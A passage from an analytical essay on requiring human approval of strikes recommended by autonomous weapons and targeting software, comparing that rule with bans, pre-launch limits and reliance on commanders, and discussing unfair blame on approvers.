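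Nominal approval is a bigger problem for this argument. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that a human's involvement in a decision is itself a form of respect, from a weaker one, that the human matters because they can consider the affected person's circumstances or hear their objections. If the strong claim is right, the approver who saw a grey rectangle for 20 seconds treated the passengers with respect, which is hard to believe. The weaker claim requires somebody to think about who is in the vehicle, and a nominal approver doesn't do that. Neither claim gives a reason to require human approval for shots at incoming missiles, which carry nobody.

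### Six reasons, several jobs

The six reasons give the human approver different jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control must always serve three functions. A *fail-safe actor* stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. An *accountability attractor* makes it legally possible to convict someone if the weapon breaks the law. A *moral agency enactor* keeps machines from making decisions about people's lives. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop could play, from correcting errors to protecting jobs, and complain that lawmakers rarely say which they want. The table matches the reasons to both schemes, although some would fit in more than one place.

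| Reason for approval | Function | Role | What the approver needs | Must someone blame the approver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch errors | Fail-safe actor | Corrective | Time, a second source and knowledge of how the software fails | No |
| Slow the attacks | None of the three | Friction | A minimum time for each decision | No |
| Refuse unlawful orders | Moral agency enactor | Corrective | The purpose of the attack, and safety from reprisals | No |
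| Take more care | Accountability attractor | Accountability | An inquiry that clears people who checked properly | Only for carelessness |
| Help investigators | Accountability attractor | Accountability | Real authority, and records of who set the conditions | No, but the approver must explain the decision |
| Respect the victim | Moral agency enactor | Dignitary | Evidence about who is there, and time to consider it | No |

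One person may not be able to do all of this. Someone outside the unit, such as a military lawyer, can refuse a commander more safely than a junior officer can. But a junior analyst who has watched the road for a week is more likely to recognise the minibus. An army that wants both strengths should appoint both people and give each a separate question to answer, since people put in less effort when they share a task.

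Crootof and colleagues also describe a "stand-in" role, in which the human's presence shows that somebody has done something about the risk, whether or not it works. They suspect many humans in the loop now serve this role. None of the six reasons supports adding a person to the strike cell only as a stand-in. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to state which role they want the human to play and then regulate the whole system, because rules that focus only on the human often fail.

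### The rivals

A government worried about autonomous weapons has options besides mandatory approval, such as banning some of them. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to ban those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. A ban prevents some strikes without relying on a human to reject them. But if no weapon may choose people as targets by itself, humans must make those choices, perhaps with software like Lavender. The ban then depends on real human approval in the cases where checking is hardest.

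Governments can also limit a weapon's targets, area and duration before launch. The Dutch government has argued that humans have enough control if commanders exercise it when planning an attack. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the Geneva talks asked states whether they accept such indirect control in some situations. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it may work for targets that planners already know about, but not for a weapon that circles for hours while civilians come and go. Their example is the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets by itself inside a box drawn by its operator. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this mode, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a human could choose the target with a laser.

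The least restrictive option is to rely on commanders and existing law. Turkey comes close to this position and, according to a UN transcript, opposes using the Geneva group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Burri argues that a conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise the conditions that make an attack permissible, and that she would be responsible for the harm if she used it anywhere else. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that she must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. She can't be confident of that in a crowded, fast-changing place, and if the attack goes wrong she can plead that nobody could have foreseen it.

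No option does best everywhere:

| | Missiles fired at a base | A vehicle on a public road | A man whom software links to an armed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each attack | Too slow in a mass attack | Useful with time and a second source | Useful only if a person can follow the evidence |
| Ban some weapons | Current proposals would still allow the defence | Stops only the weapons it covers, and not software that recommends targets | Stops weapons that choose him, but not software that names him |
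| Set limits in advance | Works well | Works if the road is closed to civilians | Cannot establish who he is |
| Rely on commanders | Works if they know the system and the airspace | Depends on what they know about the traffic | Depends on what they know about the software's errors |

Amoroso and Tamburrini combine these options. By default, a human would choose the target, either alone or from several that the software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, such as a veto for systems that only shoot down shells and missiles. Approving a single target recommended by software would also require an exception, which states might allow, for example, when planners have already chosen the target or when the weapon operates in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians around. Their rules wouldn't allow the strike cell to work as it does, even though a human approves every attack there.

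### When the trade is bad

Mandatory approval is a bad trade if approvers catch few errors and the public thinks they catch nearly all of them. Suppose the army uses the software more because the public accepts it only with a human approving each strike. If the invented test had run to 1,250 recommendations instead of 1,000, the approver with 20 seconds would have let 100 wrong attacks through, as many as if nobody had checked the original 1,000.

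If approvers catch a share *c* of the wrong recommendations, the benefit disappears when the army makes

1 / (1 − c)

times as many. For the approver who catches 20 per cent, that is 1.25 times as many. An approver who catches 60 per cent could handle 2.5 times as many before the gain was gone, but for one who catches 5 per cent, an increase of about 5 per cent would cancel it.

The Cipher Brief suggests treating near-100 per cent approval under heavy load as a warning, and regularly checking how often people overrule the software. But very good software would also produce a high approval rate, so the rate cannot replace testing the approvers.

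The trade-off also gets worse if only juniors are ever blamed. A commander who never has to answer for a 20-second limit has little reason to change it, so the next approver works under the same limit, with the next minibus in the same danger. Scapegoating then leads to civilian deaths as well as ruined careers, so weighing one career against a busload of people no longer justifies the rule.

### Who may put approvers at risk

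Any undeserved blame an approver receives comes from a fault in how armies assign blame, and none of the six benefits of mandatory approval depends on it. But lawmakers share responsibility for it, because they can foresee that an armed force may charge the person closest to an accident and keep using the system, as the Navy did after the McCain collision. If they require approval without changing how investigations work, they are choosing to expose approvers to that risk.

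Armies might be entitled to ask approvers to risk unfair blame, because they already ask soldiers to take risks for the sake of civilians. A commander may order a crew to fly lower, where the enemy is more likely to hit them, so that they can identify a target properly. An unfair reprimand seems minor by comparison, but the army itself imposes it and could avoid doing so by holding a proper inquiry, whereas the danger to the crew comes from the enemy. Even a fair inquiry will sometimes blame the wrong person, as courts do, and the army may reasonably ask approvers to accept that remaining risk.

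The commander who chose 20 seconds has no right to impose more risk than that, because the commander benefits if an approver takes the blame. A legislature has a better claim, provided it assigns the investigation to people outside the chain of command, protects approvers who refuse, and publishes how many errors approvers miss. Approvers' consent would strengthen that claim if they knew how often the "hostile" label was wrong and could turn the job down. A conscript ordered into the strike cell has not consented, so the government has an even stronger duty to protect that person from unfair blame.
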